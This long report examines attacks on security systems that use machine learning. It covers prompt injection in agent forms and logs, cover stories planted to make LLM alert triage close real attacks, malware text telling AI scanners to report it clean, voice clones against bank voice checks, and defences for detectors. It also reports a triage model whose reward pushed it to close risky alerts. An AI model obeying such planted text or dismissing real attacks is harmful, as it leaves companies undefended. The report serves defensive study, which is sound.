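Researchers carried out all the attacks described above, and there is much less evidence about attacks by criminals. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. The headline implies that criminals already use the method, but the article's summary mentions only development. A criminal may build or advertise a tool that does not work or that no one has used against a company.

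The article's weight as evidence depends on the research behind it. If investigators had recovered such a tool from a company that had lost data, that would be strong evidence of criminal use. A seller's boast on a criminal forum would be much weaker evidence, since sellers exaggerate. The claim that tools are in development gives companies good reason to prepare, but it does not alone show that criminals have stolen customer records from a support system this way.

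Headlines about these attacks are often misleading. TechRadar's headline on ReLeak refers to hackers and a campaign to steal data from victims, but the article makes clear that the "hackers" were Cato's researchers, who found no evidence of real attacks. The OECD's entry on Capsule Security's findings has a similar problem. It classes the case as actual harm because the flaws "were exploited in practice", but it names no victim, and the OECD labels the summary as AI-generated. The phrase may refer only to Capsule's own tests.

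ForcedLeak is slight evidence in the other direction. Noma's route for extracting data required control of the expired domain, which was still for sale when the researchers bought it. Criminals were therefore almost certainly not using that route at the time, although they could have used another.

Confirmed cases are hard to find, but not because the attack is expensive. An attacker needs a public form, some text and a server, and could rehearse in their own Salesforce account. Finding the right victim may be harder. The company must use an agent to process its forms, the agent must have access to something valuable, and an employee must ask about the right record. An outsider usually can't see any of this in advance, but could send the same text to thousands of companies for very little money.

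Criminals can also reach the same data without fooling a language model, by taking over a connection that already has permission to read a company's records. In late 2025, criminals compromised connections between Salesforce and Gainsight, a company whose software many Salesforce customers use. Antipov describes this as a more traditional risk. destinationCRM mentions that criminals targeted the Salesforce systems of more than 700 organisations that year, but it does not say that planted instructions played any part.

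The people who took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant in May 2026 also used an easier method than planting instructions, typing their requests directly into the chat. The case is strong evidence that criminals are interested in AI assistants. They may well turn to planted instructions if companies block simpler attacks, or if someone sells a tool that makes planting them easy.

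There may also be victims who have not been identified. The stolen data may leave in what looks like a request for an image, and the employee may see a normal answer or, as in SalesBleed, a message that the system has blocked the danger. But a written copy of the planted instruction often remains. After ForcedLeak, The Hacker News recommended that Salesforce customers search their existing leads for submissions with unusual instructions. Searching old forms and tickets at many companies, and matching them against records of outgoing requests, would provide far better evidence of criminal use than anything published about ForcedLeak or SalesBleed so far.

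## Language models as security analysts

Security teams also use language models to read text written by outsiders, much of it by the attackers they are trying to catch. Detectors raise far more alerts than analysts can check, so vendors offer language models to help with triage, the work of deciding which alerts deserve attention. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) gives Microsoft Security Copilot and Google Security AI Workbench as examples. Software collects the records behind an alert and asks the model to summarise them, label the alert as malicious or harmless, or recommend a response.

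Models can also judge an email by what it asks the recipient to do, or read a suspicious program and explain it. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes analysts who connect general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's o3, to the tools they use to take malware apart. Some of these setups let the model run commands.

Language models are attractive as security analysts mainly because they can use context that numeric detectors cannot. If an administrator triggers an alert by moving a database at midnight, for example, a language model can read the maintenance schedule and the ticket that requested the move, and conclude that the administrator had permission and the alert is a false alarm.

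### Could a language model replace the detector?

In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (September 2026), Atif and Ali compared the tree-based model XGBoost with RoBERTa, a small language model they trained to classify network flows. They took 50,000 harmless and 50,000 malicious flows from each of two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, using versions that describe flows with the same features. RoBERTa received each flow as a line of text listing the features' names and values.

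The first test used flows from the network the model had trained on, and the second used flows from the other network. In the third, the researchers moved the features of malicious flows a fraction ε of the way towards the average harmless flow. The table gives F1, which combines precision and detection rate and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

| Test | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, UNSW-NB15 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
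| Same network, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| Trained on UNSW-NB15, tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| Trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, tested on UNSW-NB15 | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| Altered attacks, ε = 0.2 | 0.619 | 0.968 |
| Altered attacks, ε = 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.945 |

Atif and Ali conclude that XGBoost is the better choice for an unfamiliar network and RoBERTa for an attacker who alters traffic. Their advice about unfamiliar networks is weak. After training on UNSW-NB15, both models caught 87% of the attacks on the other network, but XGBoost wrongly flagged 27% of harmless flows and RoBERTa 78%. A program that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.667, slightly better than RoBERTa's. XGBoost was still unusable, since it would give the imaginary company with 10 million flows a day about 2.7 million false alerts daily. When trained on the other network and tested on UNSW-NB15,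 both models missed more than 96% of attacks.

The researchers had also picked the 29 features because they let XGBoost transfer best from UNSW-NB15 to the other network, so this test favoured XGBoost. With a larger set of 36 features, XGBoost had an F1 of 0.997 on UNSW-NB15 but missed 97% of the attacks on the other network.

RoBERTa detected altered attacks much better than XGBoost. At ε = 0.2, XGBoost caught 45% of them, while the published figures imply that RoBERTa caught about 94%, and both kept their false positive rates below 1%. But the researchers changed up to 23 features directly, without checking that real packets could produce the new values. They also trained RoBERTa only once for each dataset. An attacker who studied RoBERTa might find changes that evade it more often.

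Speed is another obstacle. XGBoost processed about 5,800 times as many flows per second as RoBERTa, which processed somewhere in the hundreds. The imaginary company's traffic averages 116 flows per second, so RoBERTa might keep up with average traffic but fall behind at busy times.

RoBERTa and XGBoost received the same measurements. RoBERTa's input included neither a maintenance schedule nor any text an attacker could write. The comparison therefore does not show how useful or safe a language model is when it reads alerts.

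### Text that attackers write

A security log has to record what an attacker sent, so it preserves the attacker's own words. The table lists common examples.

| What the model reads | Text the attacker may have chosen |
|---|---|
| Email | Subject line, body, sender's display name, attachment names |
| Program or software package | Comments, file names, text stored in the code |
| Web server log | Requested address, form contents, user-agent string (which normally names the visitor's browser) |
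| Login records | Attempted username, host name of the attacker's computer |
| Domain lookups | The host name looked up |
| Cloud storage log | Names of stored files, details of requests |
| Activity on a compromised computer | A program's location, the command that started it |

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on automated investigation of intrusions, argues that designers should assume attackers can put text into logs word for word. Pandey and Bhujang point out that delivering text meant for the model takes no extra effort, because the attacker can include it in the same request that carries out the attack.

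Suppose an attacker sends an online shop a request intended to extract customer records from its database. In place of the browser's name, the attacker writes a note claiming the request is part of a security test the shop has approved. The web server logs the request, and a detector correctly raises an alert.

The triage software gives the model its instructions, the alert and the log entry in one stream of text. The model detects the attempted theft, but the remark supplies an innocent explanation, which is plausible because companies do hire testers to send such requests. The model labels the alert harmless with a confidence of 0.93. The software closes any alert labelled harmless with a confidence of at least 0.90, so no analyst sees this one, even though the attacker has not lowered the detector's score.

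A model could make this mistake even if it followed every instruction to treat log fields as data, because it could treat the remark as accurate data.

### What the software does with the answer

If the model only writes a summary, an analyst still makes the decision. The best safeguard is to show the original fields beside the summary and mark those an outsider could have written. For example, if the summary says that a visitor's activity was part of an approved test, the analyst can see that the only evidence is the visitor's own claim.

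Products may make it harder than necessary to check a model's summary against the original log. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes a flaw in Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarises log entries for cloud customers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection*, researchers steered the summary by planting text in a user-agent string on a mock victim's system. Tenable notes that the user had to click for additional details to see the full log entry. Google has since patched the flaw, SecurityWeek reports.

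A wrongly closed alert is worse, because probably nobody will look at it again. Ordinary software should decide which alerts the model may close and what evidence it needs to close them. In the example, the software could check the sender's address against the shop's own list of scheduled tests, which an outsider cannot edit. Regularly reviewing a random sample of closed alerts would also show how often the model is wrong.

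*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) sets a useful standard for closing alerts. Its model may close an alert only if it finds evidence of a harmless explanation for the activity or establishes that the alert itself contains no sign of an attack. Failing to find related suspicious events is not enough. But the rule is part of the model's prompt, so it depends on the model to apply it correctly.

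The third danger is an unwarranted automatic action. If the model can disable accounts, a false log entry might lead it to lock out the shop's own administrator. *LogJack* (2026) examines agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults and can act on what they find. An attacker only needs a way to influence the error messages that an application writes to its logs, not access to the cloud account. Showing an analyst the original entry afterwards would not restore a deleted server, so the company has to restrict the model's tools beforehand, for example by giving a triage model read-only access, and by requiring a person to approve anything hard to reverse.

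### How often planted text works

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on artificial logs of attacks such as SQL injection and attempts to log in with stolen passwords. They added four kinds of text to fields an attacker would control, and tried each combination of text type, task and defence on 120 malicious log entries.

Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label a malicious entry as harmless, but text falsely attributed to the security team did so 68% of the time. Marking every field as untrusted data cut this success rate to 15%. The rate was 22% when a keyword filter was added to the marking, a difference that may be due to chance, but 33% when the model's answer was limited to fixed labels. The researchers suggest that the false claim of authority sways the model's choice when its options are restricted, but they did not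 test this separately.

Summaries were easier to corrupt. Without defences, text that imitated the end of the log and a finished verdict corrupted 96% of summaries. Requiring the model to use a fixed template reduced this to 38%. Most of the corrupted summaries omitted the attack or played it down, so a monitor that checked only for wrong labels would miss them.

The average success rate fell from 27% without defences to 12% with the strongest defence. That average includes kinds of text that almost never worked, which an attacker would avoid. However, the logs were artificial and the model is old.

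In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested newer Google models on alerts from a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Fixed text, mostly written as instructions, made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite close the alert for one extra attack, while Gemini 4 closed no extra ones. Canale then had another language model write plausible cover stories for the attacker's activity and try again after seeing the verdict.

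Without planted text, Flash-Lite wrongly closed alerts for 19 of 46 attacks. Planted cover stories made it close 22% of the other 27 on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 wrongly closed four of 28 without planted text. A cover story made it close 17% of the remaining 24 on the first attempt, and three more attempts produced no further successes. The 17% is a rough estimate because it represents only four attacks. An outsider usually can't see whether an alert has been closed, so the first-attempt figures are closer to a real attack, unless the attacker can rehearse on a copy of the product.

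### Malware that addresses AI scanners

Criminals have also put text meant to influence language models into malicious software. In June 2025 Check Point Research described a Windows program, named Skynet by its author and uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal. It contained a request that an AI model abandon its instructions and report finding no malware. When the researchers gave the code to o3 and GPT-4.1, both carried on with the analysis. The program seemed unfinished, and the researchers could only guess why its author had included the text.

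Later that year Koi Security found a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, that posed as an add-on for a popular code checker and stole passwords and keys. The package included a sentence, never used by the program, that vouched for the code. Koi's scanner flagged the package because of that sentence. The company does not know whether the technique has fooled any security tool.

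In December 2025, The Hacker News put the number of downloads at 18,988. The downloads are not evidence that the sentence worked. OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, had listed the package as malicious since February 2024, but npm had not removed it.

Attempts to mislead these models became more elaborate in 2026. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) describes a wave of malicious Python packages, called Hades, that attackers released on 8 June. The main malicious file opened with instructions for a model to classify the package as clean. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that some files also contained text meant to trigger a model's safety rules and make it refuse to continue. Zscaler recommends that scanners escalate any file a model refuses to examine, because a scanner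 that treats a missing verdict as a pass would let the malware through.

The Tom's Hardware headline says the trick works, but the article says only that it might. Zscaler labels a false "clean" verdict as observed in the Hades file but names no scanner that returned one. The evidence about actual products suggests that the trick did not work. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) says the company quarantined six of the packages within 30 minutes of publication. Socket's AI malware detector identified the wave, according to a summary of the company's *Shai-Hulud Descends to Hades*. SC Media reports that Socket's researchers said conventional checks still worked and that the trick targeted simple systems that consult a language model first.

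SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware that it links with high confidence to North Korean activity. The program contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as a full disk or an expired session, apparently to make an AI agent give up its analysis. SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages against a triage product. The file-scanning engines on VirusTotal had not detected the program by 23 June, but the messages are unlikely to be the reason, because these engines mostly look for known patterns in files.

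None of these reports documents a product that cleared malware because of such text. The text is known to have changed only Koi's verdict, and in that case it led Koi to detect the malware. Successful attempts may have gone unreported, since researchers are less likely to examine a package that every scanner has cleared.

### How much authority to give the model

Even without planted text, a model that can close alerts freely may dismiss many real attacks. In Canale's simulation, the two Gemini models cut false alarms from about 33 a day to three, but they closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks. When Canale removed the records linking people, devices and services, the share of all attacks that still had an open alert after Flash-Lite's triage fell from 30% to 21%, while the number of false alarms stayed the same.

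Training can make a model too ready to close alerts. Canale trained a small open model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing a real attack. Sending an alert to an analyst earned 0.5 if the attack was real and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability that an alert is real, the average reward is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it on. Closing has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4, so a model that maximized its average reward would close an alert that had a 39% chance of being a real attack.

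Across six training runs, the trained model closed 43–86% of the alerts about unfamiliar types of attack, up from 36% before this training. Canale considers the reward a possible explanation but could not confirm it, because the model stated a confidence of 0.9 for every answer. The identical confidence values also made a rule based on stated confidence useless for this model.

A safer design sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and let Gemini 4 close the others only at high confidence. In three simulations, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The design missed none of the other 25, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. When Canale planted cover stories in seven attacks, the model closed two of the targeted alerts, but each attack had also raised an alert that the attacker couldn't influence.

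On these figures, a language model is worth using to clear low-risk alerts, provided that fixed rules stop it from handling the serious ones. This protection is incomplete, since Gemini 4 missed four attacks in three further simulations. The larger weakness was in detection, before triage. The system caught only 14 of 81 attacks of types for which Canale had not tuned the detection rules, and a triage model cannot catch an attack that never raised an alert.

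## Synthetic voices and caller identity checks

Some banks verify customers who phone them with a machine-learning model that compares the caller's voice with an earlier recording. Criminals can now copy a person's voice with cheap software. A copied voice may deceive the model or a human listener, and reports of voice fraud often group these cases together.

ABA Banking Journal (2024) explains that banks adopted voice checks partly because they could verify customers' identities during calls the customers were already making. Older checks had also become weak. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center told KQED that the personal data banks relied on, such as Social Security numbers, had all been compromised.

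### How a voice check works

The customer first enrols by speaking for a short time. A neural network turns the recording into a list of numbers that depends more on the voice than on the words, and the bank stores this list as a voiceprint. When someone later phones and claims to be that customer, the network computes a new list from the caller's speech. A common way to compare the two is cosine similarity:

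s = (v · u) / (|v| |u|),

where v is the voiceprint and u is the new list. The closer s is to 1, the more alike the voices are. The bank accepts the caller if s is above a threshold, so a high score helps the caller here, whereas a high score from an intrusion detector raises an alert.

The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors who pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine customers who fail. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of the two rates at the threshold where they match.

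Suppose a bank gets 20,000 calls a day from genuine customers and 100 from impostors who use their own voices. Customers score 0.70 on average and impostors 0.20, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Threshold | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Impostors accepted per day | Customers rejected per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 16% | 1% | 16 | 200 |
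| 0.45 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5 | 960 |
| 0.55 | 1% | 16% | 1 | 3,200 |
| 0.76 | 0.01% | 66% | about 1 in 100 days | 13,100 |

This bank's equal error rate (EER) is 4.8%, close to the 5% that *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports for a research system tested without faked voices.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires biometric checks, such as fingerprint and face recognition, to have a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower, and recommends a false rejection rate below 5%. The imaginary bank could meet either limit but not both.

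### Why cloned speech gets through

A voice check is secure only if no one but the customer can produce speech close to the voiceprint. Cloning software is designed to produce such speech, and it needs only a few seconds of the victim's voice. If clones scored 0.65 on average at the imaginary bank, with the same spread as before, a threshold of 0.55 would let 75% of them through. Raising the threshold to 0.76 would still let 23% through and would reject two-thirds of real customers. A customer whose voice has been copied also can't change it the way they could change a stolen password.

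Wang and colleagues tried 16 kinds of fake speech on their research system, and its error rate rose far above 5%. The least effective kind became more dangerous after the researchers passed it through a filter built to mislead speaker verification.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), published in July 2025, prohibit voice comparison, but they cover access to government systems and do not bind banks. Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference the same month that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints. His claim goes further than the public evidence, which includes no measured failure rate for any bank's system. Even without that figure, a voice match alone is a poor reason for a bank to release money.

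### How a synthetic-speech detector works

A bank can add a second model that estimates whether a machine produced the voice, regardless of whose voice it is. Many speech generators work in two stages. The first predicts properties of the sound, such as its pitch, from text or another person's speech. The second, called a vocoder, turns these properties into a sound wave and leaves slight traces that people may not hear. Developers train the detector on recordings labelled as genuine or synthetic. Early detectors used measurements engineers chose, while many newer ones learn directly from the sound wave, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026).

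*Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026) argues that most of these detectors respond to traces left by the vocoder. Neural codecs, a new kind of compression software, can leave similar traces in genuine speech. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that a detector treating these traces as proof of fakery may flag an honest caller whose speech has passed through such a codec.

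The bank can require callers to pass both the voice match and the detector, or it can combine the two scores into one. Either way, the detector will cause some honest callers to fail. If the voice match rejects 4.8% of honest callers and the detector independently flags 3%, nearly 8% will fail at least one check.

### The ASVspoof 5 results

ASVspoof is a series of public contests in detecting fake speech. The fifth used English recordings from almost 2,000 speakers, made on their own equipment rather than in a studio. The final test for detectors had 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fake ones. The fake recordings came from 16 attacks that did not appear in the training data, and seven of these included changes designed to mislead the detector, the voice-matching model or both.

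Two detectors that had done well in earlier contests had equal error rates (EERs) of 29% and 36%. The best team that used only the contest's training data reached 8.61%. In a separate category that allowed models already trained on large amounts of other speech, the best team reached 2.59%. If 1 call in 10,000 used a clone, a detector with a 2.59% error rate would still raise about 270 false alarms for every clone it caught.

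The winning detector would also have accepted every fake at the threshold the organisers had set in advance. An equal error rate is calculated using the correct answers, but a bank has to choose its threshold before the calls arrive. The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings were fake and that accepting a fake was ten times as serious as rejecting a genuine recording. For properly calibrated scores, this gives a threshold of about −0.64. The leading teams had submitted scores between 0 and 1, so every recording passed.

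Fourteen of the 34 entries in that category performed only as well as a system that accepts everything. This is partly because the rules encouraged calibrated scores but did not require them, and rescaling the scores is fairly easy. Still, a bank that installed the winning detector without checking its threshold would have had no protection. The third-placed detector had a slightly higher EER, 3.42%, but worked almost as well at the preset threshold as at its best one.

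The contest also tested voice matching and detection together, using audio suited to telephone calls. One of the organisers' own systems combined a voice-matching model with the detector whose EER was 29%. It did about as well as the same system with a detector that guessed at random.

### New generators and telephone lines

A traditional telephone line carries only frequencies below about 4,000 hertz, so it may remove some of the traces a detector relies on. Results so far suggest that unfamiliar generators are a bigger problem. A detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an overall equal error rate (EER) of 3.60% on the ASVspoof 5 recordings. The EER ranged from 2.88% to 4.48% across types of compression and transmission, and was highest in one telephone-quality condition. It varied more across attacks, from 0.48%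 to 7.74%.

In the contest's full evaluation, published in an IEEE journal, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) found that detectors did worse on speech compressed with a neural network (a neural codec) and on attacks designed to mislead the detectors.

Vendors now report much lower error rates on the same recordings. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, report an EER of 0.14% for their company's detector, and between 0.10% and 0.29% in the four telephone-quality conditions. The detector missed 302 fakes and wrongly flagged 219 genuine recordings. The company was testing its own product, but an academic leaderboard also lists low EERs, from 0.38% to 0.79%, for four competitors. However, the recordings have been in use since 2024 and vendors have had time to learn from them, so a low error rate is weak evidence that a detector would catch fakes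 from a new generator.

*Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) is more informative about unfamiliar speech. Its simple detector, based on decision trees, had an equal error rate of 0.021% on sources it had trained on. On new generators, it caught 82.5% to 99.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator. Neural detectors caught 94% to 100%, but they accepted only 71.8% to 90.7% of genuine recordings from a new source, while the simple detector accepted 98.4%. If a bank's callers sounded as unfamiliar as those recordings, a neural detector would wrongly flag from about 1 in 11 to more than 1 in 4 honest customers.

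Selvarajan and colleagues also cite other researchers' results, in which eleven academic detectors had equal error rates (EERs) of 40–50% on fake speech from social media. An EER of 50% is no better than guessing. Old training data explains part of this, since one design improved from 49% to 28% when its developers trained it on a different dataset. The social-media recordings also differ from bank calls in language and sound quality.

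Criminals can also process a cloned voice to hide signs that it is synthetic. The *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025) found that such processing still significantly reduced detection.

### Who or what the criminals deceived

In 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice, used a clone of his own voice to get past Lloyds Bank's voice-matching model and into his account. He had uploaded five minutes of his speech to a free service from ElevenLabs, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. The clone needed some adjustments before it worked, but he could then get his balances and a list of recent transactions. This was one test by a customer who could supply a good recording of himself, and Lloyds may have changed its system since.

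A British case from early 2026 is harder to classify. National Trading Standards' *Phone scams take sinister twist as victims’ voices cloned* describes how criminals phoned people, many of them older, with a fake "lifestyle survey" to collect personal and financial details. They then cloned the victims' voices and used the clones to set up direct debits. Louise Baxter, head of the organisation's scams team, told The Independent that criminals were using AI "to trick legitimate systems into processing fraudulent payments".

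The Independent's *Listen* (2026) reports that the criminals used the cloned recordings as "proof" that the victims had agreed to the payments, so her phrase need not mean that the clones had passed a voice check. A company can keep such a recording without comparing it with a voiceprint, and perhaps nobody listens to it until the customer complains. The case is good evidence that criminals clone voices to take money from accounts, but not that they have beaten a voice-matching model.

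The largest reported losses came from deceiving people. In 2026 the Italian private bank Fideuram reportedly lost $108 million after a WhatsApp message in the name of the group's chief executive and a call that imitated a lawyer's voice, according to ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do*. Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions* reports that a Swiss businessman transferred several million francs after two weeks of calls from someone who sounded like a business partner. Neither account mentions a voice-matching model, so a better one would probably not have prevented these losses.

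National totals mix different kinds of fraud too. The FBI added a section on AI fraud to its annual crime report in 2026, according to U.S. Bank. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 cites an FBI figure of $893 million lost by Americans who believed scammers, in a passage that covers phishing and romance scams as well as voice cloning. The figure can't be used to estimate how often banks' voice checks fail.

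The number of people deceived by voice clones is uncertain. According to Centrum.cz, Czech police usually do not say whether a caller used a clone or just a convincing imitation. Centrum.cz concludes that demonstrations provide better evidence of the threat in the country than police cases do. Victims can seldom tell whether the voice was cloned, because most have no recording of the call.

### What a voice match should permit

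Banks can keep using voice matching if a match alone lets a caller do very little. A match might be enough to send a caller to the right department or give general information about a product. Payments, password resets and changes of address or phone number need stronger proof of identity. Cox's test is a reason to protect balances and recent transactions as well, because a criminal who knows them can phone the customer and convincingly pose as the bank.

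The usual proof is a second factor, such as a device already linked to the customer by the bank. NIST permits even fingerprint and face checks only in combination with a physical device. Many companies text the customer a code, but NIST restricts the use of the telephone network for this and advises checking for signs such as a recent SIM change, which may mean that a criminal has taken over the number. A criminal can also phone the customer, pretend to be the bank and ask for the code. If the customer instead uses an app that holds a secret cryptographic key, there is no code to read out. The app should also display the payment or change awaiting approval, since a persuasive caller may still talk the customer into approving it.

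The bank can also hang up and call the number it already has for the customer. A cloned voice is then useless unless the criminal controls that phone. The bank should not rely on a number newly added to the account, or on the number displayed during the original call, which callers can fake.

Customers can protect themselves in the same way when a caller claims to be from their bank. Ramsey, in *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments*, advises people in Britain to end the call and dial 159, which connects them to their bank's customer service line. Ramsey also advises using a different phone or waiting at least 15 minutes when contacting any organisation. Mint reports that on 16 October 2026 the State Bank of India similarly told people to call back the person whose voice they thought they had heard.

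These measures can fail if the bank has an easier route for callers whose voices do not match. Genuine customers with a cold or a bad line need another way to identify themselves, and many banks send them to an agent. If the agent asks only for a date of birth and an address, a criminal with stolen data can fail the voice check on purpose and won't need a clone. The agent should therefore require the same second factor before making a payment or changing the customer's details.

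## Defending detectors

A bank that doubts a voice match can ask the caller for a second proof of identity. An antivirus product or a network intrusion detection system (NIDS) can usually examine only the file or the traffic, so developers try to make the model itself harder to mislead. Companies also add other checks and ways to undo the model's mistakes.

### Training on disguised attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and then train it on the inputs that fooled it. For training objects zᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, they look for the parameters θ that solve

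min_θ Σᵢ max_{z' ∈ T(zᵢ)} L(f_θ(φ(z')), yᵢ).

T(zᵢ) is the set of working versions of zᵢ that an attacker could make, and L is the loss. The maximum finds the version of each zᵢ with the highest loss, and the minimum adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on those versions. Developers alternate between the two steps. According to *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), researchers have proposed and then broken many defences, and adversarial training is the main one that has lasted.

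The inner step is slow if every altered file has to be real and working, so most researchers edit the features directly. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested whether training on these edited features protects a malware classifier from an attack that alters real program files. The training had no noticeable effect, even with four times the budget. The attack on real files changed the features in different directions from the feature-space attacks, so the training had never covered the weaknesses it exploited.

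Training on real altered files works better. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) tested eight attacks on each of 200 malicious Windows programs that a detector had caught. A boosted-decision-tree model resisted all eight attacks on 75% of the programs. After training with 1,033 altered programs, such models resisted all eight on about 95%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary files. But the training examples and the test attacks apparently came from the same software package, so an attacker with a different method might do better. *How to Train your Antivirus* also warns that adversarial training could make a model less robust in real use.

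### Features that are hard to change

Developers can also leave out features that attackers can easily change. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 properties of Windows programs that are hard to reduce without the source code, such as the number of sections and imported functions. They compared these with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. When a random forest used the 40 features instead of EMBER, its AUC fell from 96.2% to 94.6%, but the share of programs that resisted every attack rose from 81% to 98.5%.

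An expert had to choose those features, but the researchers also tried an automatic method that discards any EMBER feature that decreased in at least one example attack. The random forest then had an AUC of 95.2%, and none of the 200 programs evaded it. With a sample of that size, the true success rate of these attacks could still be as high as about 1.5%. A small fall in AUC can also hide a large rise in false alarms, because AUC averages over all thresholds and a company can use only the strictest ones.

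For network traffic, elShehaby and Matrawy proposed a similar method in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024). It scores each feature by how easily an intruder could alter it with real packets, then drops or masks the features with high scores. The detector would then not rely on duration and byte counts, which an intruder might expect it to use. They report that detection stayed solid and evasion became much harder.

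Removing features that attackers can easily change can discard useful information. In the Internet of Things study by Debicha and colleagues, a developer who removed every feature that the attacker could influence would have only five of the 13 left. Developers must also judge correctly what attackers can do, and attackers have some control even over the number of returning packets.

### Models that added content cannot fool

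A monotonic model goes further and guarantees that adding content never lowers the suspicion score. Suppose an attacker can change z only into versions z' whose features are all at least as high, so that φ(z') ≥ φ(z). If the model's score never falls when a feature rises, then

f(φ(z')) ≥ f(φ(z)) > τ,

and the detector still flags the altered file, however much the attacker has added.

In the earlier example of a simple malware detector, adding harmless features worth −0.8 each hid a program that had scored 2.1. A monotonic version has no negative weights, so the score stays at 2.1. But a legitimate remote-support tool might have suspicious features worth 1.5 and four harmless ones. It would score −1.7 on the original model and pass, but score 1.5 on the monotonic model and be flagged. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1.6 would clear the tool, along with any malware whose suspicious features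 add up to less than 1.6.

Making a detector monotonic can greatly reduce its AUC. With the 40 hard-to-change features, Gimenez and colleagues found that boosted trees had an AUC of 92.3% and resisted the tested attacks on 99% of the programs. A monotonic version resisted them on all of the programs, but its AUC was only 76.2%. If the tested attacks are the only ones that matter, the small gain in resistance doesn't justify the lower AUC. The argument for the monotonic version is that its guarantee also covers attacks nobody has tried yet, as long as they only raise features.

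Many common features do not meet that condition. If a suspicious character makes up 300 of the 1,000 characters in a file, its share is 30%. An attacker who adds 2,000 other characters reduces the share to 10% without removing anything, while the count stays at 300. EMBER includes shares of this kind, and on it the monotonic trees resisted attacks slightly less often than the ordinary ones (73.5% against 75%).

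Attackers can also swap one function for an equivalent one, which lowers one count and raises another. Gimenez and colleagues built a model, ERDALT, that learns from example attacks how to combine such features. For instance, the swap does not change the sum of the two counts. ERDALT had an AUC of 93% and resisted attack on 96% of the programs, about the same as adversarial training. Its protection depends on how completely the examples cover the possible attacks. The researchers also prove that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic model on suitably transformed features, but the proof builds those features from the scores of a detector that is already robust, so it can't be used to find one.

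Early monotonic models missed a lot of malware or raised too many false alarms. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites one that caught only 62% of malware over time in a collection of 1.1 million programs. The paper's own monotonic models for PDF files were 99% accurate on average, with false positive rates below 2%, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary neural network. A company that scans 100,000 harmless PDFs a day would get 70 false alarms at 0.07% and 2,000 at 2%.

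The best recent attempt to reduce this drawback is MalSets, a detector for Android apps described in *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026). MalSets turns each feature of an app into a list of 200 numbers and keeps the largest value in each position across all the lists. Adding harmless code can raise some of these maxima but cannot lower any. The last step multiplies the maxima by weights that are never negative and adds them up, so the added code cannot lower the total. MalSets can also process features that did not exist when the researchers trained it, which matters because 85% of the distinct features in the test period had not appeared in the training year.

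The researchers trained MalSets on apps from 2021, updated it every month and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Five attacks inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious app. In one, which the researchers had adapted to MalSets' design, the attacker knew the whole model. No attack succeeded, but the design already prevents attacks from succeeding by adding code, so the loss in F1 is more informative. MalSets had an F1 of 0.384, compared with 0.481 for the same design without the monotonic last step. Three other monotonic detectors lost between 23% and 65% of their F1, and the best of the older monotonic detectors reached only 0.239.

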